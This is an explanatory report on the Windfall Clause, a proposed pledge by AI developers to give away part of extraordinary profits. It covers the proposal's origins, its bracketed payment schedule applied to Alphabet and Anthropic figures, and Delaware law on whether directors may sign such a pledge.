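# The Windfall Clause and Early Proposals for Binding Commitments by AI Developers

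## What the Windfall Clause is and where it came from

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI developer promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The developer makes the promise years before it has any serious prospect of such profits, and would owe little or nothing in an ordinary year. Researchers at the University of Oxford set out the full proposal in 2020. No developer has announced signing one.

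*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) works through an example in which a firm signs in 2019 and its AI business earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060 (in 2010 dollars). That would be a little under 2% of world output, which an OECD forecast puts at $268 trillion a year by then. Under the sliding scale sketched in the paper, the firm would owe about $488 billion for that year, roughly a tenth of its profit. The paper uses $5 trillion for ease of illustration and does not claim that such a profit is likely.

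### From a passage in *Superintelligence* to a legal proposal

The name and basic idea of the Windfall Clause come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which deals with machines that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom wanted something that developers could agree on early, without formal treaties and without speeding up research. He proposed a norm called the common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He offered a "windfall clause" as an example of how commercial firms could still take part. A firm would pay its shareholders in the usual way up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everything above the ceiling would go to all of humanity in equal shares, or by some other universal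 moral standard. Since a firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling, signing would cost it almost nothing. Bostrom thought that states could make the same promise about their share of world GDP, and that a voluntary commitment might later become law and treaty.

For some years nobody took the idea further. Cullen O'Keefe, who became the lead author of the 2020 report, explained why in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). People at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where the proposal took shape, liked the clause but worried that a promise to give away a fortune might breach the duty of loyalty and care that company directors owe their shareholders. In the summer of 2018 the institute asked O'Keefe, then an intern, to research the question. He concluded that directors could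 lawfully sign, and the project grew from that research.

Meanwhile, his colleagues were working on why the benefits should be shared. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016, revised 2018) argued that everyone endangered by a technology is owed a share of its benefits. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would bear some of the risk if somebody built a superintelligent machine, so they argued that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if things go well. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, added that it may be possible to set up commitments to redistribute the wealth while nobody knows who will end up with it.

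Cullen O'Keefe presented early findings in the summer of 2019. A short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), followed that December, and the full report came out in January 2020. O'Keefe wrote both with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, all at the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI, a likely signatory, helped fund the report, and O'Keefe had taken a job there by the time it appeared.

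The Oxford version sets the profit threshold as a share of world economic output, whereas Bostrom suggested a fixed sum of a trillion dollars. The two thresholds are close, since a trillion dollars was about 1.2% of world output in 2017. Firms would hand over a rising share of the profits above the threshold, rather than all of them as in Bostrom's sketch. The Oxford version also leaves open who receives the money.

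### The terms of the proposal

Windfall profits are annual profits that amount to a substantial share of gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1% of GWP or more as a guide and count profit before income tax. They preferred a share to a fixed sum because an amount that seems huge today could seem modest in a much richer economy.

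In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues defined the windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. This definition does not quite match the 1% guide. A company could in principle earn more than 1% of gross world product from oil, without AI, and AI could transform the economy while twenty firms split the proceeds and none reached 1%. The numerical version is more practical because an accountant can check it.

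An ex ante commitment is a promise that someone makes before anyone knows whether, or for whom, it will become costly. In this case, a firm makes the promise before any firm has a serious prospect of a windfall. The firm that agrees to the clause is the signatory. The other party to the contract is the distributor, which receives the money and spends it or passes it on. A university or even a nation could in principle sign, but *The Windfall Clause* concentrates on private corporations because they led AI development and because their directors' duties to shareholders raised the hardest legal question.

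### The argument and its weak points

The case for the clause rests on four empirical claims and one moral claim. They are not presented as a formal proof, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

The factual case begins with the claim that profits on this scale are possible. Some economists class AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine as a general-purpose technology, one that changes nearly every industry. If AI systems could replace human labour in most tasks, growth might far exceed what those precedents suggest. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that cheap human-level machine intelligence could multiply world GDP by several orders of magnitude within a few years.

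Business history suggests that a windfall is unlikely. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product that year, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm that had ever reached 1%. Even if a firm's technology produces large gains for the economy, competition can pass most of them on to customers. O'Keefe and colleagues called a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and replied that the clause is meant only for that case. This is a fair defence against the charge that the clause is a mistake, but a weaker one against the charge that it is irrelevant, which they acknowledged was the real point of the objection.

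The wealth could also come without the profits. In his 2019 talk *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe thought it more likely that firms would start to run themselves for the benefit of insiders, with no real accountability to shareholders, than that money would stop mattering. Such a firm might report little profit to share.

Suppose the profits do come. The argument next needs them to fall to very few owners, which is again an empirical matter. O'Keefe and colleagues give three mechanisms:

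- Automation could shift income from wages to capital, and a small part of the population owns most capital.
- Digital industries have large economies of scale and low costs for each extra customer, which favours one or a few dominant firms.
- A system that learns in one field and applies the lessons in another would reward companies that hold data and do business in many fields at once.

The third mechanism is the most specific to AI and the easiest to doubt. *The Windfall Clause* concedes that if skills prove hard to transfer between fields, AI might produce many separate monopolies, one to an industry, with no firm dominating across them. Learning methods that need less data would weaken the advantage of size, and so would privacy laws. The paper acknowledges that economists are far from agreement, and claims only that a radical change in market structure is a serious possibility. That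 is enough to support a promise that costs little unless the change happens.

The proposal's most distinctive claim is that a promise costs least while nobody knows which firm will win. Suppose that in 2019 the $5 trillion firm had a 1% chance of reaching that profit by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year forever. O'Keefe and colleagues discounted those payments at 10% a year to a present value of about $65 billion, then took 1% of that to get an expected cost of $649 million. This is a little over one and a half times what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away that year. (They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.08 billion.) A large technology company could bear either cost. But the expected cost is proportional to the assumed probability, so it would be ten times as large for a firm that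 put its own chances at 10%.

The best reason to doubt the claim is that the calculation assumes all firms are equally uncertain about who will win, when they may know a good deal about their own prospects. The companies with the best chances would then find the clause expensive and decline to sign, while those with no chance would sign because they would never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this reasoning. They write that a firm's willingness to sign should count as evidence that it is not close to a windfall, and they called the project time-sensitive for the same reason. A strong contender might still sign for reasons of goodwill, recruitment or politics.

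Finally, *The Windfall Clause* argues that a binding promise is worth more than a statement of principle. By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, and critics had begun to call the practice "ethics washing". In his talk, O'Keefe described the clause as "a commitment mechanism, not just an agreement in principle". He told the Future of Life Institute that it would let outsiders test a firm's devotion to the common good.

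The contract would have to be enforced against one of the most powerful organisations in the world when it had the most to lose by complying. O'Keefe and colleagues list bribery and threats against judges and lawmakers among the risks, and say that a contract alone cannot secure the rule of law.

*The Windfall Clause* calls the clause a "costly signal" of ethical intent, which is in some tension with its argument that firms should sign early because signing costs so little. The paper does answer a related objection, that a clause cannot be both cheap for firms and valuable to the public. It argues that shareholders discount distant losses steeply, while the public has no reason to discount the harm of a badly arranged future in the same way. This explains why the clause could be worth having, but not why signing one would be strong evidence of good character.

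None of this gives a reason to share anything without a moral premise, roughly Bostrom's common good principle. The Oxford report supports this premise in several ways, including the argument that fairness is owed to people who bear the risk and the argument that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Bostrom and colleagues add that vast wealth makes generosity cheap. If the world economy grew enough, 5% of it could pay every person a basic income of $40,000 a year. In such a world, they argue, making sure that nobody gives zero might matter more than whether a rich state gives 1% or 10%.

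Larks, a pseudonymous former equity analyst, challenged the moral premise in the comments on *FHI Report*, the Oxford team's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Larks argued that high profits do not in themselves harm anyone, so a levy on profit is a poor way to make firms answer for the damage they do. Larks also cited the Chamley–Judd result, a standard result in economics according to which taxing investment slows growth and leaves everyone poorer in the long run, including the people the tax was supposed to help. O'Keefe partly conceded both points. He agreed that the clause would discourage some innovation and that this was a real drawback, and he admitted that he had not known some of the literature. But he argued that windfall profits would probably accompany large risks to the public, much as petrol sales accompany wear on the roads, so charging for one is a tolerable way to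 pay for the other. This argument relies on a correlation, and its strength depends on how dangerous one expects the profitable systems to be.

### What the authors hoped it would do

O'Keefe and colleagues gave four public reasons for the clause. The first was job loss. If machines could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, many workers might become unemployable through no fault of their own, and poor countries could lose the route to development that relies on cheap factory labour. The second was the concentration of wealth, and of the political power that tends to follow it. The third was a smoother transition, since windfall payments could serve as a kind of "unemployability insurance" and people who expected to gain from AI would have less reason to support drastic measures against it. The fourth was that each signature would strengthen the norm that developers should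 build AI for the common good.

Without a windfall, only the last of these could do much, apart from any reassurance people took from knowing the promise existed. Automation could put millions out of work while a dozen companies each earned half a percent of GWP, and the clause would yield very little. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges this and supports other measures alongside the clause, including public solutions such as taxation. It presents the clause as something a few firms could adopt without waiting for a government.

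They also wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the clause, all things considered, and that a public debate would be worthwhile even if it ended in rejecting the clause. Asked on the Future of Life Institute's podcast why the world needed a Windfall Clause, O'Keefe said he "wouldn't say that we need" one, only that it might be one mechanism among others. The report asks for help, particularly from economists, in studying how such a promise would change the behaviour of firms and their investors. It adds that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives.

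## How much a firm would owe

A schedule called the windfall function sets how much a firm owes the distributor, based on the firm's profit for the year as a share of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched one version in 2019 and kept the same rates in their 2020 report. They offered it as a proof of concept that specialists in corporate finance and taxation would need to rework, but it is precise enough to test on real companies.

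### The brackets

The function works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

Suppose a firm's profits equal 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP. It owes 1% of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of the remaining 1%, which is 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of the firm's profits.

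With GWP at $268 trillion, the $5 trillion firm of 2060 owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion.

The average rate rises much more slowly than the rate on the last dollar. The table below gives the author's calculations. Its last column applies the schedule to world output in 2025, which was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

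| Profit as a share of GWP | Owed as a share of GWP | Average rate on profit | Owed at 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% | $10.6 billion |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10.5% | $247 billion |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18.1% | $2.1 trillion |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34.0% | $8.0 trillion |

Brackets of this kind avoid a sudden jump in the bill. A rule that charged a firm 20% of its entire profit once it reached 1% of GWP would create one. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a firm earning just under $1 trillion would owe $9 billion and keep $991 billion, but one more dollar of profit would raise its bill to $200 billion. The firm would then have to earn about $1.24 trillion to keep as much as before, so it would have a strong reason to stay below the threshold. Under the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues drew up, the extra dollar would add 20 cents to the bill.

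The marginal rate jumps from 1% to 20% when a firm's profits pass 1% of gross world product. Hiding $10 billion of profit would save a firm $100 million below that threshold and $2 billion above it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a firm just above the threshold owes close to the same total as one just below it. This addresses the worry that firms would keep their profits below the threshold, but not the twentyfold increase in the reward for hiding profit.

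A typical Fortune 500 company already gives roughly 1% of its profit to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a windfall would bring something like a second tax. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm reaching the 50% bracket, reasoning that a company with a 20% profit margin would need at least half of all the revenue in the world. This overstates the difficulty, because GWP counts only the value each business adds, while revenue counts the same goods again at every stage of production. The firm would need sales equal to half of GWP, which is a smaller share of the world's total sales. With a 50% margin, it would need sales equal to a fifth of GWP.

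### Six aims and the conflicts between them

O'Keefe and colleagues set out six aims for any windfall function:

- Transparency: outsiders should be able to check easily whether a signatory has paid what it owes.
- Sensitivity to scale: the amount should depend on the size of the world economy when the payment falls due.
- Adequacy: the payments should be in proportion to the problems that the clause is meant to address.
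- Small early payments: a firm should owe a little as it approaches a windfall.
- An incentive to keep earning: a firm should always keep more money when it earns more.
- Competitiveness: signing should not leave a firm much weaker than rivals that have not signed.

The fourth aim calls for small payments, which would give the firm practice in complying and give the distributor a reason to set up its procedures while little money was at stake. The payments would also serve as evidence in court, since a firm that had paid for several years would find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound.

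O'Keefe and colleagues judged that their sketch at least roughly meets all six aims. But the aims conflict, and simple arithmetic (again this report's own) shows how much.

Tying the brackets to the size of the world economy can make the payment inadequate. The 2060 example relies on an ordinary growth forecast. If advanced AI made the world economy ten times larger than forecast, at $2,680 trillion, the firm with $5 trillion of profit would be in the 1% bracket and would owe about $23 billion instead of $488 billion. The smaller payment may be right if nearly everyone is richer, but if the growth goes mostly to owners of capital, firms would owe the least in the kind of economy the clause was meant to address.

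The payments would also be less adequate if many firms split the profits. Twenty firms that each earned profits of 0.9% of GWP would together earn 18% of GWP and owe 0.16%. A single firm that earned 18% would owe 5.8%, about 36 times as much.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that the rates would raise significant funds for humanitarian purposes, which is a lower standard than their own definition of adequacy. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP in 2025 would have owed $247 billion, or about $31 for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people. That money could do a great deal of good if the distributor spent it on the poorest, but it could not replace the wages of a large part of the world's workforce.

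Higher rates would raise more money but make signatories less competitive. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026. A signatory that owed $247 billion a year would give away more than that entire budget, while a rival with the same profits and no clause could spend the money on computing. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that any firm earning more than 1% of GWP is already extremely competitive and could still invest enormous sums. That argument is convincing for a firm far ahead of everyone else, but less so when two firms are of similar size and only one has signed.

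The incentive to keep earning also looks weaker once taxes are counted. The schedule uses profit before income tax. If a firm in the 20% bracket also paid the 21% American federal tax on its full profit, it would keep 59 cents of each extra dollar. In the 50% bracket, it would keep 29 cents. The firm would still gain by earning more, as the aim requires. O'Keefe and colleagues left taxes out of the schedule because of the complexity, but accepted that a final version might have to allow for them.

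"The Windfall Clause" acknowledges that early payments might put some firms off signing. It also suggests that a firm with a better chance of a windfall might agree to give a smaller share, to offset its higher expected cost. Such terms could attract the strongest contenders, but they would reduce payments from the firms most likely to earn a windfall. They would also replace one public schedule with private bargains that outsiders would find harder to compare. A rate that rose smoothly, without brackets, would remove the jump at 1% but would be harder for most people to follow.

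### The schedule applied to today's profits

In 2018 the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with estimated profits above 0.1% of GWP, so no technology company would have owed even the small early payments.

That is no longer true, because Alphabet crossed the first threshold in 2024, according to accounts that the website edgar.tools tabulated from the company's filings. The table compares Alphabet's pre-tax profit with the IMF's estimates of world output. The amounts owed are the author's calculations.

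| Year | Alphabet's pre-tax profit | 0.1% of GWP | Owed under the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $85.7 billion | $107.2 billion | Nothing |
| 2024 | $119.8 billion | $111.6 billion | $82 million |
| 2025 | $158.8 billion | $118.2 billion | $407 million |

The 2025 payment would be about 0.26% of Alphabet's pre-tax profit, well below the 1% or so that large American companies typically give away. If the clause let a firm count its ordinary donations, Alphabet might not have to pay anything extra. Alphabet would have needed a profit of about $1.18 trillion, more than seven times what it earned, to reach the 20% bracket that year.

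For 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple would each owe $10 million for every $1 billion of pre-tax profit above $118.2 billion. A company with $150 billion in profit would owe $318 million. None of the three would owe more than $10.6 billion unless it earned a windfall.

These results depend on how one measures the world economy. The IMF also publishes a figure at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. By that measure, world output in 2025 was $210.3 trillion. The first threshold would rise to about $210 billion, and Alphabet would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed taking the figure from a designated body such as the World Bank, and thought the remaining ambiguity would cause few disputes. The contract would have to specify the type of exchange rate as well as the institution. It would also need a rule for revisions, since the IMF's April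 2026 tables give only a projection for 2026 ($126.3 trillion).

### Profits that exist only on paper

The amount owed depends just as much on how profit is defined. Alphabet's pre-tax profit in 2025 included $129 billion from operations and $29.8 billion of "other income", which comes from outside its day-to-day business and includes gains on investments. Without that other income, Alphabet would have owed $109 million instead of $407 million.

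The difference became much larger in 2026. In the second quarter, Alphabet recorded a net profit of $112.1 billion, perhaps the largest quarterly profit any company has ever made. Roytburg attributed most of it to $99 billion of gains on shareholdings, chiefly in the AI developer Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX. Alphabet had sold some shares, but the gains also included increases in the value of shares it still held.

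Under the schedule, those gains would add $990 million to Alphabet's bill for the year, provided that its other profits alone exceed the $126 billion threshold. They probably will, since Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter was $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and four such quarters would come to $162 billion. In the same quarter Alphabet recorded a net loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, which would reduce the bill by $87 million.

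Here the gain and the loss fell in the same year and partly cancelled out. The schedule applies to each year separately, so a loss in the following January would not have reduced the payment for 2026. This would cost firms more in the higher brackets. A firm that earned 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next would owe 0.209% of GWP over the two years, compared with 0.018% if it had earned the same total profit evenly across both years.

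Averaging profits over several years would reduce this problem. The drafters could also count gains only when the firm sells the shares, but the firm could then hold them indefinitely. A third option is to use operating profit, which excludes gains on shareholdings. That would suit a company that earns its money from its own products, but it would miss a company that owns large minority stakes in the developers earning the money.

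### When a firm reinvests everything

Anthropic would owe nothing under the schedule, although Roytburg reported that its valuation by private investors reached $965 billion in 2026. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study of the legal structures of AI companies, cites a securities filing in which Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. Alphabet would owe money partly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

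Even if Anthropic had spent nothing, its $33.2 billion of revenue would have been far below the first threshold, so its losses are not the main reason for this result. Reinvestment would matter for a much larger company. A developer with $3 trillion of revenue and $3 trillion of costs would owe nothing, despite controlling spending worth more than 2% of the world economy.

This is plausible. Lévesque points out that AI companies must keep raising money to cover the growing cost of training and running their systems. She cites a May 2026 news report that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter but probably wouldn't stay profitable because of its spending on infrastructure.

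O'Keefe and colleagues recognized that a signatory might deliberately hold down its profits, for example through unnecessary capital spending. Such spending would reduce profits slowly, because accountants spread the cost of buildings and equipment over the years in which a company uses them. A firm that bought $100 billion of chips with a five-year life would typically deduct about $20 billion a year. This is how Alphabet could plan to spend more on capital projects in 2026 than its entire 2025 pre-tax profit and still expect to report a profit. Salaries, rented computing and most research spending, which are among an AI developer's largest costs, reduce profit immediately.

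Whether reinvestment cheats the distributor depends on what happens to the money later. Consider a firm well inside the 20% bracket with $100 billion to spare. If it reports the money as profit, it owes $20 billion. Suppose it spends the money on research instead and earns an extra $150 billion five years later. It then owes $30 billion. The distributor has waited five years and received half as much again, a return of about 8.4% a year, and the shareholders have earned the same return on their part. In this case the clause does not favour either choice, and the distributor is in the position of a patient investor with a 20% stake. (The calculation is the author's own and leaves out tax.)

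The result changes if the later profit falls in a higher bracket. In the 50% bracket, shareholders would keep $75 billion of the $150 billion, less than the $80 billion they could have had at the start, so the firm would do better to stop investing.

The delay could also do harm even if the firm eventually paid the full amount, because people who lost their jobs during those five years would receive nothing when they most needed help. The profits might also never appear. Wasting a dollar to avoid a 20-cent payment would cost shareholders the 80 cents they would otherwise have kept, but it can still benefit executives if the dollar buys them prestige, influence or very high pay. A company run for its insiders, which O'Keefe had thought a real possibility, could avoid showing profits this way indefinitely.

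Two definitions of profit would each solve part of the problem. If the clause added research spending back into profit, a firm could not avoid the obligation by reinvesting, but it would owe money it had already spent. If the clause counted only money that leaves the firm, such as dividends and share buybacks, it would not penalise investment, but a firm that paid no dividends could postpone its obligation forever. The second definition is close to Bostrom's original idea, which limited what shareholders could receive.

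The payment could also be based on revenue. The 2019 paper at one point describes the pledge as a percentage of "marginal revenue", although its schedule uses profit. A charge on revenue would apply even to a developer that spent everything it earned, and accountants could easily check it. But it would charge a shop with a 2% margin at the same rate as a software company with a 50% margin, and could turn the shop's profit into a loss.

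### Market value as the trigger

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a schedule based on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, looked "especially promising". Market capitalisation is harder for a firm to manipulate than profit, because pushing down the share price would anger the firm's owners, whereas making profits look small need not hurt them. It also reflects investors' expectations, so it would register a coming windfall years before the profits arrived. O'Keefe and colleagues noted the drawback that a firm might have to pay when it had made no profit.

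Anthropic shows how serious this could be. Its valuation of $965 billion is about 0.76% of projected world output for 2026. If the drafters simply applied the existing brackets to market value, Anthropic would owe 1% of everything above $126 billion, or about $8.4 billion a year. That is a quarter of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and it would have to find the money while making an operating loss. (These calculations, and those in the next paragraph, are also the author's own.)

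A sensible schedule based on a company's value would use higher brackets, however, because a company is normally worth many times its annual profit. Suppose investors pay 25 times a year's profit for a typical large firm. A profit of 0.1% of GWP then corresponds to a value of 2.5% of GWP, or about $3.2 trillion in 2026, and a windfall corresponds to about $32 trillion. At those thresholds Anthropic would again owe nothing. Switching from profit to value would make it owe something only if the drafters also chose to start charging firms much earlier.

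The rates would also have to change, because a firm's market value is an estimate of everything it will ever earn, while its profit covers only one year. An annual charge of 1% on the value of a firm worth 25 times its annual profit would take a quarter of that profit. It would also charge the firm for the same expected earnings every year until they arrived, and if investors had been too optimistic, the firm would have paid on earnings that never came.

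Private companies are also harder to assess because they have no daily share price. Their valuations come from occasional deals with investors, who may have other business with the company. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and has promised it up to $30 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to buy large amounts of computing from Google. Roytburg describes a circle in which Alphabet's money helps raise Anthropic's valuation, Anthropic spends some of that money on Google's services, and Alphabet records the higher valuation as profit. The tax consultant Robert Willens said Alphabet could control or influence the value of one of its own assets. That valuation would determine what Anthropic owed under a clause based on market value, and it already affects what Alphabet would owe under one based on profit.

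A loss-making firm could pay in shares instead of cash. Another solution would be to use market value to determine when a firm begins to owe money and profit to determine when it has to pay. Anthropic could then build up a debt during its years of losses and settle it once it had the income. But its investors would know about the debt and would offer less for its shares.

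## Whether directors may make such a promise

Directors would sign the clause, but shareholders would bear its cost. The worry that had held the idea back at Oxford was that signing would breach the directors' fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care they owe the company and its shareholders. After researching the question, O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he did not think it "a particularly hard case", because the clause resembled things corporations already do. His argument is convincing for a firm with a small and distant chance of a windfall, but less so for a firm that expects one soon.

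O’Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, the legal home of more large American corporations than any other state.

### The power to give and the duty to give sensibly

Until some time after the Second World War, lawyers disagreed about whether a company could give money away. State legislatures settled the question by writing the power into their corporation laws, as Open Casebook's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* explains. Section 122(9) of Delaware's corporation law lets every company "make donations for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes".

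The statute does not specify when directors may use this power. *Professor Bainbridge Precises Corporate Philanthropy* (2017) notes that Delaware's statute, unlike California's, does not expressly drop the requirement that a gift bring the company a specific benefit. Delaware directors therefore need a business reason for giving.

A benefit to the company is rarely hard to find, because of the business judgment rule. Courts presume under this rule that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal interest in the decision or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise the court does not ask whether the decision was wise. Jill Fisch, a law professor whom O’Keefe and colleagues quote, writes that the expected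 benefit may even be intangible or uncertain.

The benefits of signing the Windfall Clause would be goodwill among customers, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, who found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. This finding is only a correlation, and AI developers are known for paying high wages. But a board needs only a rational belief that the company will benefit, not proof.

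The choice of recipient can also affect whether the business judgment rule protects a director. Delaware courts have held that a director who works for a nonprofit is not independent of its major donors. A director who drew a salary from the distributor would probably lose the rule's protection. Sitting on a charity's board has not, by itself, had that effect.

For gifts, Delaware courts also require that the amount be reasonable. Judges use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, now 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. The test comes from a 1969 case, *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*. According to Quimbee's case brief, Girard Henderson asked the board of a company he controlled to give stock worth $528,000 to a foundation for a camp for underprivileged boys. His ex-wife's holding company, a large shareholder, sued. The court upheld the gift, which was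 about 2.8% of the company's $19.1 million income that year.

### The Occidental museum

The Delaware courts considered a much larger gift twenty years later. In 1989 the oil company Occidental Petroleum agreed to build a museum in Los Angeles for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and name it after him. According to Justice Holland's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), Occidental would spend about $50 million on construction and an estimated $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the museum's running costs, and it would charge no rent for thirty years. Several groups of shareholders sued.

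The objecting shareholders and Occidental disagreed about the size of the gift. The construction and the annuity together came to 15% of Occidental's 1988 pre-tax earnings of $574 million, but the construction budget included a garage for Occidental's own use, and the free rent had no obvious price. O'Keefe and colleagues found one legal brief that put the gift at 7% of net income and another, from the objecting shareholder Alan Kahn, that put it at 15% to 17%. Only the 7% estimate would fall within the 10% guide.

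In *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), Delaware's Court of Chancery declined to choose between these figures. The judge found the gift "within the range of reasonableness" given Occidental's net worth, its income and the tax benefits. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year, also without settling the size of the gift.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that the courts upheld the gift, which slightly overstates the result. One group of shareholders had already agreed to settle, and the judge only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, given the strength of their claims. He thought it "reasonably probable" that the shareholders would fail to prove that the gift wasted the company's assets. He also called the settlement "meager" and said that he might have voted against the museum if he had sat on the committee that approved it. The Supreme Court then asked only whether he had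 abused his discretion. The case is good evidence that Delaware judges are reluctant to second-guess a gift, but neither court ruled that a company may give away 15% of its earnings.

Occidental's procedure also mattered. A committee of eight outside directors considered the museum with the help of a 96-page legal memorandum. The law firm that wrote the memorandum also represented Hammer personally, and the committee hired independent lawyers only after the court expressed concern that it had none. A board that wanted to sign the Windfall Clause would need independent legal advice from the start and a record that includes an honest estimate of the company's chances of a windfall.

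O'Keefe and colleagues list six modern legal challenges to corporate giving, in Delaware and elsewhere, all of which the company won. Two of the six were friendly suits, in which both sides wanted the court to confirm that the company could give. None involved a promise that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Judging the promise on the day of signing

A payment under the clause could exceed the 10% guide. Under the sample schedule, a firm with profits equal to 10% of gross world product (GWP) would owe 18.1% of those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors made the promise, not by the eventual payment. The expected cost is the payment multiplied by the chance of ever owing it, discounted because it lies far in the future.

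Delaware courts generally do not hold directors liable when a sensible business risk turns out badly. If they did, directors would avoid risk, and shareholders would earn less in the long run.

The most helpful precedent for applying the principle to a promise is *In re Tyson Foods* (2007). Tyson, a meat company, had promised a consultant's wife benefits that would continue after his death. The Court of Chancery remarked that, even if shareholders called the payments pure waste, the relevant figure would be the cost of the risk when Tyson signed the contract, not the amount it eventually paid. The remark supports the clause, but it was an aside in a case about payment for services. O'Keefe and colleagues cite no decision that values a charitable promise this way.

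*The Windfall Clause* also compares the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. One valuation earlier that year had put the company at $100 million. In 2012 and 2013 he used the options to buy 120 million shares for $7.2 million, when the shares were worth about $5.35 billion. No board could have justified paying him that much in 2005, but the options were an ordinary form of pay. Six cents was the market price of a share when Facebook issued them, and nobody knew whether the price would rise.

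The comparison with Facebook supports judging a promise by its value at signing, but it is weaker evidence that this particular promise is a good bargain. In return for its options, Facebook received the work of a chief executive whose pay depended on the share price. A signatory receives goodwill, which is harder to value and could fade decades before the first large payment.

### What the promise costs

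The $649 million estimate for a firm signing in 2019 applies this reasoning to a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion a year from 2060. O’Keefe and colleagues take off 10% for each of the 41 years in between, which leaves about 1.33 cents of each dollar. A series of payments that shrinks by 10% a year adds up to ten times its first payment, so the value of the whole obligation in 2019 is:

$488.12 billion × 0.0133 × 10 ≈ $64.9 billion

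A 1% chance of owing that sum comes to $649 million, or $1.08 billion by the standard method of discounting. The calculation also treats inflation inconsistently. The payments are in 2010 dollars, which exclude inflation, but the 10% rate is a cost of capital for software firms, and such rates normally include it. At 2% annual inflation, the matching rate would be about 7.8% and the expected cost about $3 billion. All of these sums are small for a company the size of Alphabet, which could give away $15.9 billion before reaching 10% of its 2025 pre-tax profit.

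The probability and the date matter much more. The table below shows the result under other, purely illustrative assumptions, with the same annual payment and 10% rate.

| Chance of a windfall | First payment | Expected cost, by the original method | Expected cost, by standard discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | In 41 years | $649 million | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | In 41 years | $6.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
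| 1% | In 5 years | $29 billion | $33 billion |
| 10% | In 20 years | $59 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | In 5 years | $288 billion | $333 billion |

If there is a 10% chance of a windfall in five years, the promise would cost nearly twice Alphabet's pre-tax profit for 2025. No court has approved a corporate gift that large relative to a company's earnings.

A court could not apply the tax guide to a developer that is losing money, such as Anthropic, because there is no taxable income to take 10% of. It would have to look at the company's overall worth, which was one of the factors the judge considered in the Occidental case.

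### When a windfall is close

O'Keefe and colleagues accept a limit to their defence, writing in an appendix that merely agreeing to the clause would not breach the directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". The directors of companies most likely to earn a windfall would therefore have the least legal freedom to agree to the clause.

The 2060 date came from a survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast for machines outperforming people at every economically relevant task was 2061. A board signing today would have to use its own forecasts. If the company had told investors to expect enormous profits within a few years, its directors could hardly argue in court that a windfall was remote.

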